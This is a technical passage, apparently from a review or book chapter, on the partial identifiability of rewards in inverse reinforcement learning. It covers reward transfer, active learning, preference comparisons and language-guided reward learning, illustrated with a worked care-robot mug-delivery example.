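In effect, the person receives the credit on entering a state and loses it on leaving. Suppose the caregiver can carry the mug through a hallway, the hallway has a credit of 10, every other state has a credit of 0, and γ is 0.9. Entering the hallway then adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 points, and leaving it on the next move subtracts 10. Because that loss comes one move later, it also counts for 0.9 × 10 = 9. The two cancel, so the caregiver behaves exactly as they would if the hallway had no credit.

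The credits also cancel along any longer trip, except the one for the starting state. Every policy that starts there loses the same amount, Φ(s₀), so their ranking stays the same.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains why shaping also doesn't affect noisy choices. The choice probabilities in a state depend only on the differences between the values of the available actions. Shaping lowers all of these values by the same amount, Φ(s), so the differences stay the same.

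Cao and colleagues turn this into a recipe for every reward that fits a given policy. With β = 1, pick any value v(s) for each state, and set

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

A person with this reward follows the policy π, and v(s) is the reward they can expect from state s onwards. The policy contains no information about v. If v is zero everywhere, the reward is just the logarithm of the policy. For the resident, that means −0.223 for choosing B and −1.609 for choosing A, a gap of 1.386 again. Rawat and Rust use this reward as a warning because it fits the behaviour perfectly but generally isn't the true one. It provides no more information than behavioural cloning would, since it rewards the resident for doing what she usually does.

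Economists often get a unique answer by fixing the reward of one action in every state. A researcher might assume that waiting is always worth zero, and then calculate the rewards of the other actions. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous". For a resident in pain, waiting for a painkiller is probably worth much less than zero. The calculated rewards would then be wrong, although the model would still match all her choices.

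The fourth change, which Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose again that crossing the rug has a 1 in 10 chance of a spill. A reward of −10 for a spill and 0 for a dry crossing averages −1. So does a reward of +8 for a spill and −2 for a dry crossing, because 0.1 × 8 − 0.9 × 2 = −1. A person with the first reward function, who dreads spills, therefore crosses the rug as often as a person with the second, who enjoys them.

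Demonstrations cannot determine the reward for outcomes that never happen. If every mug has a tight lid, the caregiver's routes contain no information about how bad a spill would be. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for tasks that may have continuous states and actions. For a given starting point and set of transition probabilities, the reward is identifiable only up to potential shaping and changes that affect only events of probability zero.

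If the reward depends only on the state and action, all the results of an action earn the same reward, and redistribution on its own is impossible. Skalse and Abate show that this restriction helps less than it appears to, because a designer can still apply shaping and average it over the possible results, which gives the formula that Cao and colleagues use.

### When adding a constant changes the choice

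In an endless task with a discount factor γ below 1, adding the same number c to every reward doesn't change how policies rank, because it raises the value of every policy by c/(1 − γ). This is a case of potential shaping in which every state has a potential of −c/(1 − γ).

Adding a constant to the reward at each step is also harmless when every run has the same number of steps. In an exercise session that always has 30 prompts, every policy collects the constant 30 times, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both analyse tasks with a fixed number of steps, and set the potential or value after the last step to zero.

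The mug delivery ends when the mug arrives, after 4 moves on route A or 6 on route B. A constant therefore adds 4c to one route and 6c to the other. Starting from weights of 0 and 0.693, which predict B on 80% of days, here is what happens:

- Adding 1 to every move raises the predicted share of B to 97%.
- Subtracting 1 from every move lowers it to 35%, so the resident would now usually choose A.

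This also means a constant reward can explain the resident's choices after all. If every move earns 0.693 and closeness doesn't matter, the model predicts B on 80% of days only because B is longer.

Subtracting 1 from the reward for every move raises w_t from 0 to 1 and leaves w_c unchanged. The pair of weights 1 and 1.693 still predicts 80% because it also raises w_c by 1. Route A then loses 4 more points for its moves and 2 more for its close moves, while route B loses 6 more for its moves, so the gap stays at 1.386. This is potential shaping, where each position's credit is the number of moves plus the number of close moves still to come. It works because moves plus close moves happen to add up to 6 on both routes. A third route with a different total could distinguish between the pairs of weights in the table.

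Skalse and Abate's results cover adding a constant to the reward, but only for trajectories that never end. A modeller can fit a delivery into that framework by adding a final state where nothing happens and every further step earns zero. Adding the constant then leaves behaviour unchanged only if the modeller also adds it to those idle steps.

In a task that ends, it is easy to accidentally change which behaviour is best, because rescaling rewards to run from 0 to 1 is a natural way to tidy them up. Amin and Singh rescale by subtracting the smallest reward and dividing by the range, which is correct in their setting, where the task never ends. In the mug task, weights of 1 and 1.693 give −1 for an ordinary move and −2.693 for a close one. After rescaling, an ordinary move earns 1 and a close move earns 0, so route A earns 2 and route B earns 6. If the robot could also wander for 20 moves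 away from the resident's face before delivering the mug, that trip would earn 20 and go from the worst of the three to the best.

### What unlimited demonstrations leave open

Skalse and Abate work out exactly which changes to the reward function leave behaviour unchanged under each standard behavioural model. They build on *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023), which also compared what different kinds of data can tell us about the reward function.

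"Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning" analyses the noisy demonstrators assumed in Bayesian IRL and causal entropy IRL. For both, if the robot knows β, which sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions, two rewards give the same policy if and only if they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution, or both. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is a function of the state. Redistribution changes the rewards for reaching particular next states while keeping the expected reward for each state and action the same.

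Shaping lowers every policy's value by the same amount, and redistribution doesn't change any policy's value. The robot may therefore have the wrong reward, but it still ranks all policies correctly in the environment where it learned. An unknown β only rescales the reward by a positive factor, which doesn't affect the ranking either.

The result is weaker for optimal demonstrators, because the robot then cannot detect any change to the reward function that keeps the same actions optimal. A modeller can pick any value for each state, choose rewards so that the optimal actions have exactly those values, and make the other actions worse by any amount. The robot still learns which policies are best, but usually not how the rest compare. Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in every environment with more than one state or more than two actions.

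The mug example shows the difference if the 20-move detour is also available. Here are two pairs of weights under which B is the best option:

| Option | Reward, w_t = 0.1 and w_c = 1 | Share if noisily rational | Reward, w_t = 1 and w_c = 2 | Share if noisily rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | −2.4 | 12% | −8 | 12% |
| Route B | −0.6 | 71% | −6 | 88% |
| 20-move detour | −2.0 | 17% | −20 | Under 0.001% |

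An optimal person would choose B every time under either pair, so a robot too wide for route B could not tell from those choices whether to pass close to her face or take the long detour. If the person were noisily rational, the robot could find out by counting how often they took the detour.

Even the result for optimal demonstrators assumes that they take each optimal action some of the time. If two routes are equally good and a caregiver always takes the same one out of habit, the robot can't tell whether the other route is just as good or much worse.

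People who make mistakes reveal more about their reward function than people who don't. A noisily rational person makes a mistake less often when it would lose them more reward, so the size of the loss can be inferred from how often they make it. If the resident picks A on 4 days out of 10 instead of 2, the inferred gap in reward between the routes falls from 1.386 to 0.405. A perfect chooser would pick B every day in both cases, so their choices wouldn't show the size of the gap.

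This only works if the noise depends on the difference in reward between the options. Suppose the resident wants B every day, but on a random 2 days out of 10 she is distracted and says "A". Her choices then reveal no more about how strongly she prefers B than an optimal person's would. A robot that assumes she is noisily rational would still calculate a reward gap of 1.386, because its model of her behaviour is wrong.

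The reassuring results also depend on how people discount the future. Many behavioural studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically, steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that, whereas an MDP applies the same factor γ to every step of delay. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, find that IRL generally can't recover enough about such a person's reward to identify even the best policy. This is a concern for care robots, which often have to weigh discomfort now against a benefit weeks later, as in rehabilitation exercises.

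### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

If many rewards are equivalent, it isn't obvious how to measure the error in an inferred one. Comparing two rewards number by number can be misleading. A very small reward and its negative are almost equal numerically, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders. Multiplying a reward by a thousand greatly changes the numbers without changing how it ranks policies.

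Skalse and Abate solve this with a family of measures called STARC, short for standardised reward comparison. The calculation has three steps:

1. Replace each reward with a standard version that is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping and redistribution. One way is to pick any fixed policy π and calculate how much better or worse each action is than following π.
2. Divide the result by its overall size, so that units don't matter.
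3. Measure the distance between the two results.

Their default version gives a distance from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 is the largest possible distance.

If the resident makes a single choice among the three options in the mug example, the default version subtracts the average reward from each option's reward, scales the three results to form a vector of length 1, and halves the straight-line distance between the two reward functions' vectors. Weights of 0.1 and 1 are 0.53 away from weights of 1 and 2, even though both make B the best option. With only routes A and B available, all three pairs of weights from the first table are at distance 0 from one another.

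The main reason to use STARC is its link to regret, the value a person loses because the robot acted on the wrong reward. Let J₁(π) be the value of a policy under the person's true reward R₁, and let R₂ be the robot's reward. If R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (highest J₁ − lowest J₁) × distance(R₁, R₂)

where U is a constant that doesn't depend on the rewards or the policies. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss. Skalse and Abate also prove the reverse: if the distance is large, some change of policy that looks acceptable under R₂ causes a large loss under R₁. They show that any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

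Suppose the resident's true weights are 0.1 and 1, the robot believes they are 1 and 2, and it can't fit through route B. It takes route A, which is worth −2.4 to her, instead of the detour, which is worth −2.0. She loses 0.4, or 22% of the gap between her best and worst options. Her loss could be larger in other choices, since the bound covers the worst case.

In these terms, the rewards that fit a noisily rational or causal entropy demonstrator are all at distance 0 from one another in the original environment, whereas those that fit an optimal demonstrator can be far apart. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems* presents a related framework for measuring how much performance drops in a particular application when an algorithm picks the wrong reward from the set that fits.

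### Acting for someone and understanding them

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the robot will do with the reward. Skalse and Abate say that an application tolerates the ambiguity if every reward that fits the demonstrations leads to the same result. The inferred reward needs to match a person's real intentions when IRL is used to understand what they want, but this isn't essential when it is used to imitate them.

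A robot that only has to choose between routes A and B can use any of the three pairs in the first table, because B is better under all of them. The choice of pair matters when the resident's daughter asks the robot whether her mother minds having a hot mug near her face. The weights 0 and 0.693 imply that her mother minds, while −1 and −0.307 imply that she likes it.

The robot also cannot tell whether she enjoys having the drink brought to her. Depending on the pair, a delivery along route B is worth 0, −6 or 6. To compare a delivery with no delivery, the robot would have to see her choose between them, and a resident whose tea arrives at four o'clock every day may never make that choice. A care home that used inferred rewards to measure well-being could get almost any answer, depending on how the software happened to set the free numbers.

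Comparisons between people have a similar problem. Suppose two residents want help at the same time, and the robot goes first to the one with the larger inferred weights. If it assumes the same β for both, it will favour the person who chooses more consistently. A resident with dementia who cares just as much might choose less consistently and so have to wait.

Bayesian IRL makes the assumptions explicit but doesn't remove the ambiguity. The likelihood depends only on w_c − w_t, so even unlimited choices would determine only that difference. Given the difference, the robot's beliefs about w_t would be the same as in the prior. A prior under which few people enjoy waiting would make the weights −1 and −0.307 very unlikely, but that conclusion would come from the prior, not from the resident's choices.

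A weak assumption is sometimes enough to show that the resident minds having the mug near her face. If she doesn't enjoy delay, so that w_t is at least 0, then w_c must be at least 0.693, and she does mind. The assumption is probably right for most people. But a lonely resident might want the caregiver to take the longer route because it prolongs the visit, and her daughter is more likely than the robot to know whether that is the reason.

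## Using a learned reward in a new home or task

Suppose the resident in the mug illustration also takes her tea in a second room. Route A is the same there, with 4 moves, 2 of them close to her face. Route B has to go around a table and takes 10 moves instead of 6, so it is now worth −10w_t. Three pairs of weights fitted her choices in the first room equally well, but they make very different predictions for the second:

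| w_t | w_c | Share of B, first room | Share of B, second room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 1.693 | 80% | 7% |
| −1 | −0.307 | 80% | 99.5% |

In the first room, the number of moves plus the number of close moves was 6 on both routes, so adding 1 to both weights took 6 points off each route. In the second room, the total is 6 for route A and 10 for route B, so the same change takes 4 more points off route B than off route A.

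This disagreement is a problem for a robot that has only seen the first room, but it also makes the second room worth watching. Suppose the resident chooses B there on 3 of 10 deliveries. For a noisily rational person, the two rooms give two equations:

2w_c − 2w_t = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386

2w_c − 6w_t = ln(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.847

Subtracting the second from the first gives 4w_t = 2.234, so w_t = 0.558 and w_c = 1.252. She dislikes both delay and closeness, so the explanation that she enjoys waiting no longer fits. With ten deliveries in each room, the estimates are still rough, with 95% intervals of about 0.04 to 1.07 for w_t and 0.04 to 2.46 for w_c. More deliveries will narrow these intervals, but no number of deliveries in the first room alone could have separated the two weights.

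### How a small change can mislead

Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard behavioural models can guarantee that a learned reward will transfer safely. If the transition probabilities in the new setting differ in even one state, a reward can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still lead to the wrong policy there. For any observed behaviour, some rewards that fit it are as far apart in the new setting as the STARC distance allows.

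In the earlier rug example, one reward gives −10 for a spill and 0 for a dry crossing, and the other gives +8 for a spill and −2 for a dry crossing. Both average −1 per crossing when the chance of a spill is 1 in 10. In a home with a thicker rug, where the chance is 3 in 10, the first averages −3 and the second +1, so a robot that had learned the second reward would go out of its way to cross the rug.

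Even a tiny change can do the same. A reward of +1,000 for a spill and −112.2 for a dry crossing also averages about −1 when the chance of a spill is 10%, but at 11% it averages about +10. Such a reward is implausible, but the theorem puts no limit on the size of rewards. If a designer limits them to between −10 and +10, going from 10% to 11% changes the average by at most 0.2. A slightly thicker rug is therefore probably much less dangerous in practice than the theorem suggests, though that protection comes from the designer's limit and not from the demonstrations.

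Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem, because potential shaping cancels at only one discount factor. In the earlier hallway example, a caregiver gained 9 points on entering and lost 10 on leaving one move later. At γ = 0.9, the loss is discounted to 9 points and cancels the gain. If the robot plans with γ = 0.8, the loss is discounted to 8 points, so each visit is worth 1 point and the robot has a reason to keep stepping into the hallway.

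One way to get a definite answer is to pick a single reward from the set by a fixed rule and transfer it. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) does this by fixing the average reward in each state under a chosen policy. It then combines demonstrations from the old setting with records of how the new setting behaves, and these records needn't come from an expert. The method estimates the reward and plans with it jointly, because doing the two in sequence passes errors in the reward estimate straight into the plan. This removes the leading effect of one kind of error from the old setting, though other sampling errors remain. Experiments with a sepsis simulator agreed with this analysis.

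This makes the transfer more accurate for the reward that the rule selects, but the rule can still select the wrong reward. In the mug example, one such rule would set w_t to zero. This leads to a confident prediction that the resident will choose route B 80% of the time in the second room, where they actually choose it 30% of the time.

### Watching the same reward in two settings

Cao and colleagues show when a second setting resolves the ambiguity. A single policy leaves one free number per state, the value of being in that state. Two settings leave two free numbers per state, but the same reward must fit both policies, which gives one equation for each pair of state and action. A task the size of CARESSER's memory exercise, with 36 states and seven levels of help, gives 252 equations in 72 unknowns.

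If the settings differ enough in their transition probabilities, discount factors or both, these equations either have no solution or determine the reward up to an added constant. Cao and colleagues tested different discount factors on a random problem with 10 states and five actions. With one policy, at a discount factor of 0.95, their algorithm reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but found the wrong reward. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, it recovered the true reward up to a constant from all six starting points, apart from small numerical errors. They gave the algorithm the exact policies and transition probabilities, so the test doesn't show how much data a robot would need.

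Their definition of "different enough" is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a test that can be calculated. For each action and setting, they multiply the transition matrix by the discount factor and subtract the result from the identity matrix, then combine these matrices into one large matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of the large matrix (its number of independent columns) is one less than twice the number of states. For the memory exercise, that would be 71. The test extends to any number of settings. In a simulated 100-state grid, two experts were enough, one whose moves were random 20% of the time and another whose moves were random 40% of the time.

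Estimating the weights precisely can take a lot of data even when the rooms pass the test. If route B took 7 moves in the second room instead of 10, both weights would still be identifiable in principle. But with ten deliveries in each room, the interval for w_t would be about four times as wide, from roughly −1.5 to 2.6, and returning it to its original width would take about 16 times as many deliveries. Small errors in estimated transition probabilities can also make the rank look higher than it is, so Rolland and colleagues give a stricter version of the test that allows for them.

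They also found a case where no number of settings is enough. The state may include something that changes regardless of what the person does, such as the weather. If the resident gets 5 extra points in every state when it is sunny, the bonus never affects her choices, so no rearrangement of the room will reveal it.

A robot can often transfer a reward without identifying it completely. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward consistent with experts' behavior in the observed settings gives the best policy in a new setting if and only if watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. In one simulation, an agent crossed a grid while random wind pushed it around. The reward could never be fully identified, but after observing four experts, each under a different wind pattern, observing more experts added no information about it. The recovered reward gave the best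 policy under a new wind pattern.

This condition depends only on the transition probabilities and discount factors. So, in principle, a robot could estimate the transition probabilities in a new home and check whether its learned reward will carry over before anyone gives a demonstration there.

### What "up to a constant" takes for granted

Mug deliveries end after different numbers of moves, so adding a constant to the reward for every move can change which route is best. The data from the two rooms happen to determine this constant, because it would show up in w_t. They don't determine the bonus for the drink arriving, since both routes earn it in both rooms, so the robot still can't tell whether the resident wants tea at all.

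A more serious limitation is that all of these results rely on a behavioural model to convert choice frequencies into differences in reward. Cao and colleagues assume that the person is noisily rational to a known degree, β, in both settings. If the robot has the wrong β but the true β is the same in both rooms, both weights are wrong by the same factor and their ratio, w_c/w_t = 2.24, is still right. But suppose the resident takes her tea in the second room late in the evening, when she is tired and her β is half as large. The correct weights are then w_t = 0.770 and w_c = 1.463, a ratio of 1.90.

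The error can be worse if her choices aren't noisily rational. Suppose she always wants the better route but gets distracted and says the wrong letter on 20% of days in the first room and 30% in the second. Her choices then show only that B is better in the first room, so w_c is at least w_t, and that A is better in the second, so w_c is at most 3w_t. Any ratio of w_c to w_t between 1 and 3 fits, however many deliveries the robot records. A robot that assumes noisy rationality would still settle on 2.24.

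Even in a single setting, the models tolerate very little error. Skalse and Abate show that the noisily rational and causal entropy models still rank policies correctly if β is wrong, but not if the model is wrong in any other way. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't follow the idealised model. Their results also hold for a broader family of models, but they don't establish whether any of them describes people better.

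### Choosing which settings to watch

If the robot knows only that the ratio w_c/w_t is between 1 and 3, it could ask the resident about a third room where route B takes 8 moves. A resident who always wants the better route would want B there only if w_c is at least 2w_t, so either answer halves the range.

Amin and Singh develop this idea for an optimal demonstrator whose reward depends only on the state, assuming an experimenter who can build any environment. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by having the demonstrator choose between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament. For every other state, the experimenter offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the demonstrator finds the two options about equally attractive.

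The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the required precision. For 36 states and a precision of 1%, it is about 19. The method should not be used in this form in care, because it would mean offering a resident a 10% chance of being scalded to learn how much she dislikes waiting.

Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter with a limited choice of environments. Their algorithm picks the environment that is guaranteed to rule out the most candidate rewards, observes the agent there and repeats. They tested it on a simulated agent in a 10-by-10 maze, where the experimenter could only move the walls. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. In a single maze, an agent heading for the 10-point square may pass a 1-point square on the way, so an observer can't tell whether the smaller reward matters to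 it, but moving the walls can force the agent to choose.

After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's reward averaged 0.27 points. The better of two methods that picked mazes at random had an error of 0.97, and the best single-maze method had an error above 5. These figures assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every square, which is much more information than a recording of a few walks provides.

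*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to noisily rational demonstrators. Its algorithm first cycles through all available settings to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the setting that would reveal the most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward that matter for transfer. The guaranteed upper bound on the error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many settings are available. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

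For a noisily rational person, the most extreme setting is not the most informative. If route B took 20 moves, a resident with weights of 0.558 and 1.252 would choose it about once in 600 deliveries. Ten deliveries would almost certainly all follow route A, so they would reveal very little about the exact weights.

Villin and colleagues assume known features, a known β and one reward shared by all settings. If the demonstrator doesn't fit the model, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the demonstrator's behaviour is from optimal. The approach suits places where changing the setting is easy and getting a demonstration is hard, such as a robotics laboratory, and it could also suit a training flat for caregivers. Moving a resident's armchair in her own home to see how she reacts is an imposition, and she should have a say in it.

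### Assuming that the reward is simple

A robot can also learn a reward from fewer settings if its designer assumes more about the reward. Two rooms were enough for the mug because the designer had decided that only time and closeness matter. In a 400-state model of a company's investment decisions, Rolland and colleagues found that two experts weren't enough to identify an unrestricted reward, because the matrix had a rank of 552 and identification required 799. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the same two experts were enough to identify it exactly.

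*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* addresses a harder problem, in which the reward can change during the task and nobody has listed the features. It considers two assumptions. The sparsity assumption is that the reward rarely changes. Under this assumption, the algorithm works backwards from the end of the task and starts a new period only when one fixed reward can no longer explain the behaviour in the current period. The rank assumption is that the reward at every step combines a few unknown features whose weights change.

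The researchers tested the rank assumption on a simulated agent whose interest shifted between a home square and a water square. They learned the reward in an open 5-by-5 grid and used it in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with squares that were hard to leave. In both altered grids, the policy based on the learned reward predicted the agent's behaviour almost as well as the one based on the true reward, and better than two existing methods did. The algorithm was given the agent's exact policy for this test.

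Learning from recordings was much harder. In a test of the sparsity assumption, the reward changed five times in 50 steps. The algorithm needed 8 million recorded runs to find all five changes reliably, and with 200,000 runs it found about one. At one delivery a day, recording 8 million runs would take almost 22,000 years. A reward with two known features would need far less data. But with too little data, the algorithm reports fewer changes than there were, so it could miss a real change in what a resident wants.

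### Which conditions a home can meet

The most realistic second setting is another room in the same home. For example, the same resident drinks tea in the kitchen and in the bedroom, where the distances differ, so nobody has to arrange an experiment. Rolland and colleagues point out that observing one person adapt to changing surroundings would also work, such as when a family moves the furniture. The robot should probably ignore the first few days after such a move, when people may still be following old habits.

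Even then, the resident may not have the same reward in both places. A hot mug near her face could bother her more when she is lying in bed. Observational repeated IRL allows for her caring more about some errands than others, but not for a change in how much she minds closeness. With two rooms and two weights, the robot can't detect such a change, because some pair of weights fits almost any two choice frequencies. A third room provides a check. If B takes 8 moves there, weights of 0.558 and 1.252 predict that she will choose it on 57% of deliveries. If she chooses it on 1 of 10, her reward or her way of choosing has probably changed between rooms.

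A change in the person's abilities can also act as a second setting. Someone who starts using a walking frame faces different transition probabilities, and if her wishes stay the same, her new choices give new information about them. But the illness or fall that made the frame necessary may well have changed her wishes too.

Different discount factors are harder to obtain. A resident can't switch from discounting the future at 0.95 per step to 0.25 on request. Two residents may differ in patience, but the robot would have to know both discount factors and assume that the residents otherwise want the same things.

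Care homes are least likely to meet that last assumption. Suppose the resident in the first room has weights of 0 and 0.693 and chooses B there 80% of the time. The resident in the second room has weights of 1 and 2.576 and chooses B there 30% of the time. A robot that pools their choices again gets weights of 0.558 and 1.252, which match neither resident's. If the first resident then moves into the second room, the robot will predict that she chooses B on 30% of deliveries, when she would choose it on 80%.

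Pooling demonstrations is easier to justify when caregivers follow the same written protocol, such as a fixed way of helping someone out of a chair. The shared reward would describe the protocol, and the robot would still have to learn each resident's wishes separately.

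## Adding comparisons, words and questions to demonstrations

A robot can also narrow down a reward by asking about choices that never came up in the demonstrations, so it doesn't have to wait for a change such as someone moving the furniture.

### What a comparison adds

When a person compares two robot behaviours, X and Y, the usual model is the noisily rational one:

P(prefers X to Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(X) − R(Y))))

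This is called the logistic choice model. At β = 1, an option that is better by 1 point is chosen 73% of the time, and one that is better by 2 points is chosen 88% of the time. The advantage of a comparison is that the robot picks the options. It isn't a richer kind of evidence in itself, since the same formula described the resident's choices between routes A and B.

Three pairs of weights fitted the resident's choices in the first room equally well. Suppose the robot considers them equally likely, and shows her route B next to a version of route B with four extra moves, none of them near her face:

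| w_t | w_c | Chance she prefers the shorter trip | Probability of these weights after she picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 1.693 | 98% | 65% |
| −1 | −0.307 | 2% | 1% |

One answer almost rules out the idea that she enjoys waiting, which unlimited choices between A and B could not do.

Researchers measure the value of a question by its information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it already knew the weights. The question about the extra moves provides 0.58 bits, while asking about A and B again provides none, because all three pairs give the same prediction. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) point out in *Masked IRL* that no comparison can provide more than one bit, and that methods that rely on comparisons alone often need thousands of them.

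Comparisons can also include doing nothing, so they can show whether the resident wants tea at all. If the robot offers a choice between tea along route B and no tea, and she chooses tea on 9 afternoons out of 10, then tea along route B is worth ln 9 ≈ 2.2 more than no tea. With the two-room estimate of w_t = 0.558, the arrival of the tea is worth about 5.5. As with demonstrations, an unknown β could make all of these numbers too large or too small by the same factor.

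The questions with the highest information gain can be unpleasant to answer. *Improving through Interaction* explains that a robot learns most by showing options it currently rates about equally. As its estimate approaches the truth, those options all become mediocre, so the person sees no progress. In simulations with four features, choosing questions purely by information gain gave the most accurate weights. But 14 students who taught one robot to hand over objects and another to make gestures ranked this method last on average. They preferred the paper's own method, which shows clearly different options and gradually moves them towards the person's earlier favourites. The students' true rewards were unknown, so the study could measure how the teaching felt but not how accurately the robots learned.

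### Comparing ways of being helped to walk

A wearer can't demonstrate how an exoskeleton's motors should push, but can feel the difference between two settings. Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, used this to learn the preferences of eight healthy adults with a mean age of 27. They described the assistance with six features, three each for the backward and forward swing of the thigh: the strength of the push, the point in the stride where it peaked and the time it took to build up.

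The program generated 40 random settings. Each participant walked on a treadmill and compared 12 pairs of settings, with 20 seconds on each setting and 5 seconds without assistance in between. After every answer, the program updated its estimates of six reward weights and chose the next pair.

The participants ended up with different preferred settings. In a second round, the researchers asked each person to compare their preferred setting with altered versions of it. Most people stuck with their original choice, but four of the eight did not when the researchers altered the build-up time. Ramella and colleagues suggest that people are less sensitive to build-up time once the peak suits them. It could also be that 12 answers, which give at most 12 bits of information, are too few to estimate six weights well.

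Participants consistently chose settings in which the motors wasted less power working against their movements. This gives the choices some independent support, because the algorithm had not used this measure. But the true rewards were unknown, and the reward model was a weighted sum of the features, which puts the best value of every feature at one end of its allowed range. The model therefore can't represent a preference for the push to peak in the middle. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

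The learned reward also applies to motor settings, so it doesn't explain why someone likes a setting. If the person gets a different exoskeleton, the comparisons have to start again. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) of Stanford University instead define the reward over what happens to the wearer's body, such as how much energy walking takes. Their program learns two models at once. One predicts how each setting affects the body, and the other infers from comparisons how much the person values those effects. The wearer compares each new setting with the previous one, so every trial provides an answer. The program picks the setting that should most reduce its uncertainty about close comparisons, both now and in later questions.

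They tested this on 30 simulated users with known rewards over eight outcomes. The simulated users gave noisy answers and gradually adapted to the device. The table shows how many comparisons the program needed to predict preferences with 10% error:

| How the program chose its questions | Comparisons | Time at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 958 | 32 hours |
| By information gain about the reward | 563 | 19 hours |
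| By the new method | 413 | 14 hours |

Even 14 hours of walking is too much for most people in rehabilitation. But the test included many pairs of nearly equal settings, and without those, about 50 comparisons were enough. That may be the more relevant figure for choosing a comfortable setting, since picking the worse of two nearly equal settings makes little difference to the wearer.

Park and Collins also found that errors increased sharply when the program did not measure an outcome that mattered to the user, but only modestly when it measured irrelevant ones. This is a concern for care because pain and fear of falling are hard to measure with sensors and so are likely to be left out. The method has not yet been tested in human trials, so it is unknown how well it would handle these outcomes.

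### Saying what matters

A caregiver can use words to tell a robot which parts of a demonstration matter. Suppose the caregiver guides the robot's arm in a curve around a laptop, and the arm ends up near a seated person. The caregiver might want the arm to avoid the laptop, stay close to the person or both. If the caregiver adds "Stay away from the laptop", the robot can infer that the curve was meant to protect the laptop, not to keep the arm near the person.

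Masked IRL builds on maximum entropy IRL and uses a neural network that takes in both the state and the instruction. It adds two steps:

1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the state, and marks each part of the state as relevant or irrelevant. For the laptop instruction, only the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop should be relevant.
2. During training, the algorithm randomly changes the irrelevant parts, one at a time, and penalises any change in the reward that results.

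In symbols, the algorithm minimises

L_IRL + λ Σ |r(s with part j changed) − r(s)|

where the sum runs over the states in the demonstrations and the irrelevant parts j of each state. The first term measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A simpler approach would delete the irrelevant parts from the input, but then a single mistake by the language model could hide something important for good. With a penalty, the network can still use a wrongly marked part if the demonstrations strongly support doing so.

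The researchers tested this on a robot arm delivering a coffee mug on a table with a laptop and a person nearby. The state was 19 numbers giving positions and rotations. The simulated people cared about up to five features: the distances to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the tilt of the mug. Each feature had a weight of 1, −1 or 0, which gives 242 possible preferences.

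The main baseline, LC-RL, gave its network the same instructions but had no penalty. Another baseline deleted the irrelevant parts. The researchers tested both masking methods with perfect masks and with the language model's masks, and scored each learned reward by how often it picked the better of two new trajectories. Masked IRL beat earlier language-based methods by up to 15% and used up to 4.7 times less data. Deleting the irrelevant parts worked well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's masks, which supports the choice of a penalty.

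These results are easy to interpret because the true rewards were known. However, the instructions matched the features that the simulated people cared about, so anything an instruction left out was irrelevant. Real people usually mention only what is on their mind. If the resident in the mug illustration says "Keep it away from my face", a language model might mark the length of the trip as irrelevant, even though she does mind waiting. A strong penalty would then push w_t towards 0, and setting w_t to 0 gave a badly wrong prediction for the second room.

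The tests also provide little evidence about trade-offs, because all the relevant features had weights of the same size. An instruction can specify that both time and closeness matter, but it usually won't specify that a close move is as bad as 2.24 ordinary ones.

Instructions can also be vague. To interpret "Stay away", the researchers gave a second language model the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and asked which instruction would explain the difference between the paths. If the demonstration bends away from the table, the person probably meant "Stay away from the table". When several readings were plausible, the model could return all of them. Across six preferences, its answers included the correct reading 76.4% of the time.

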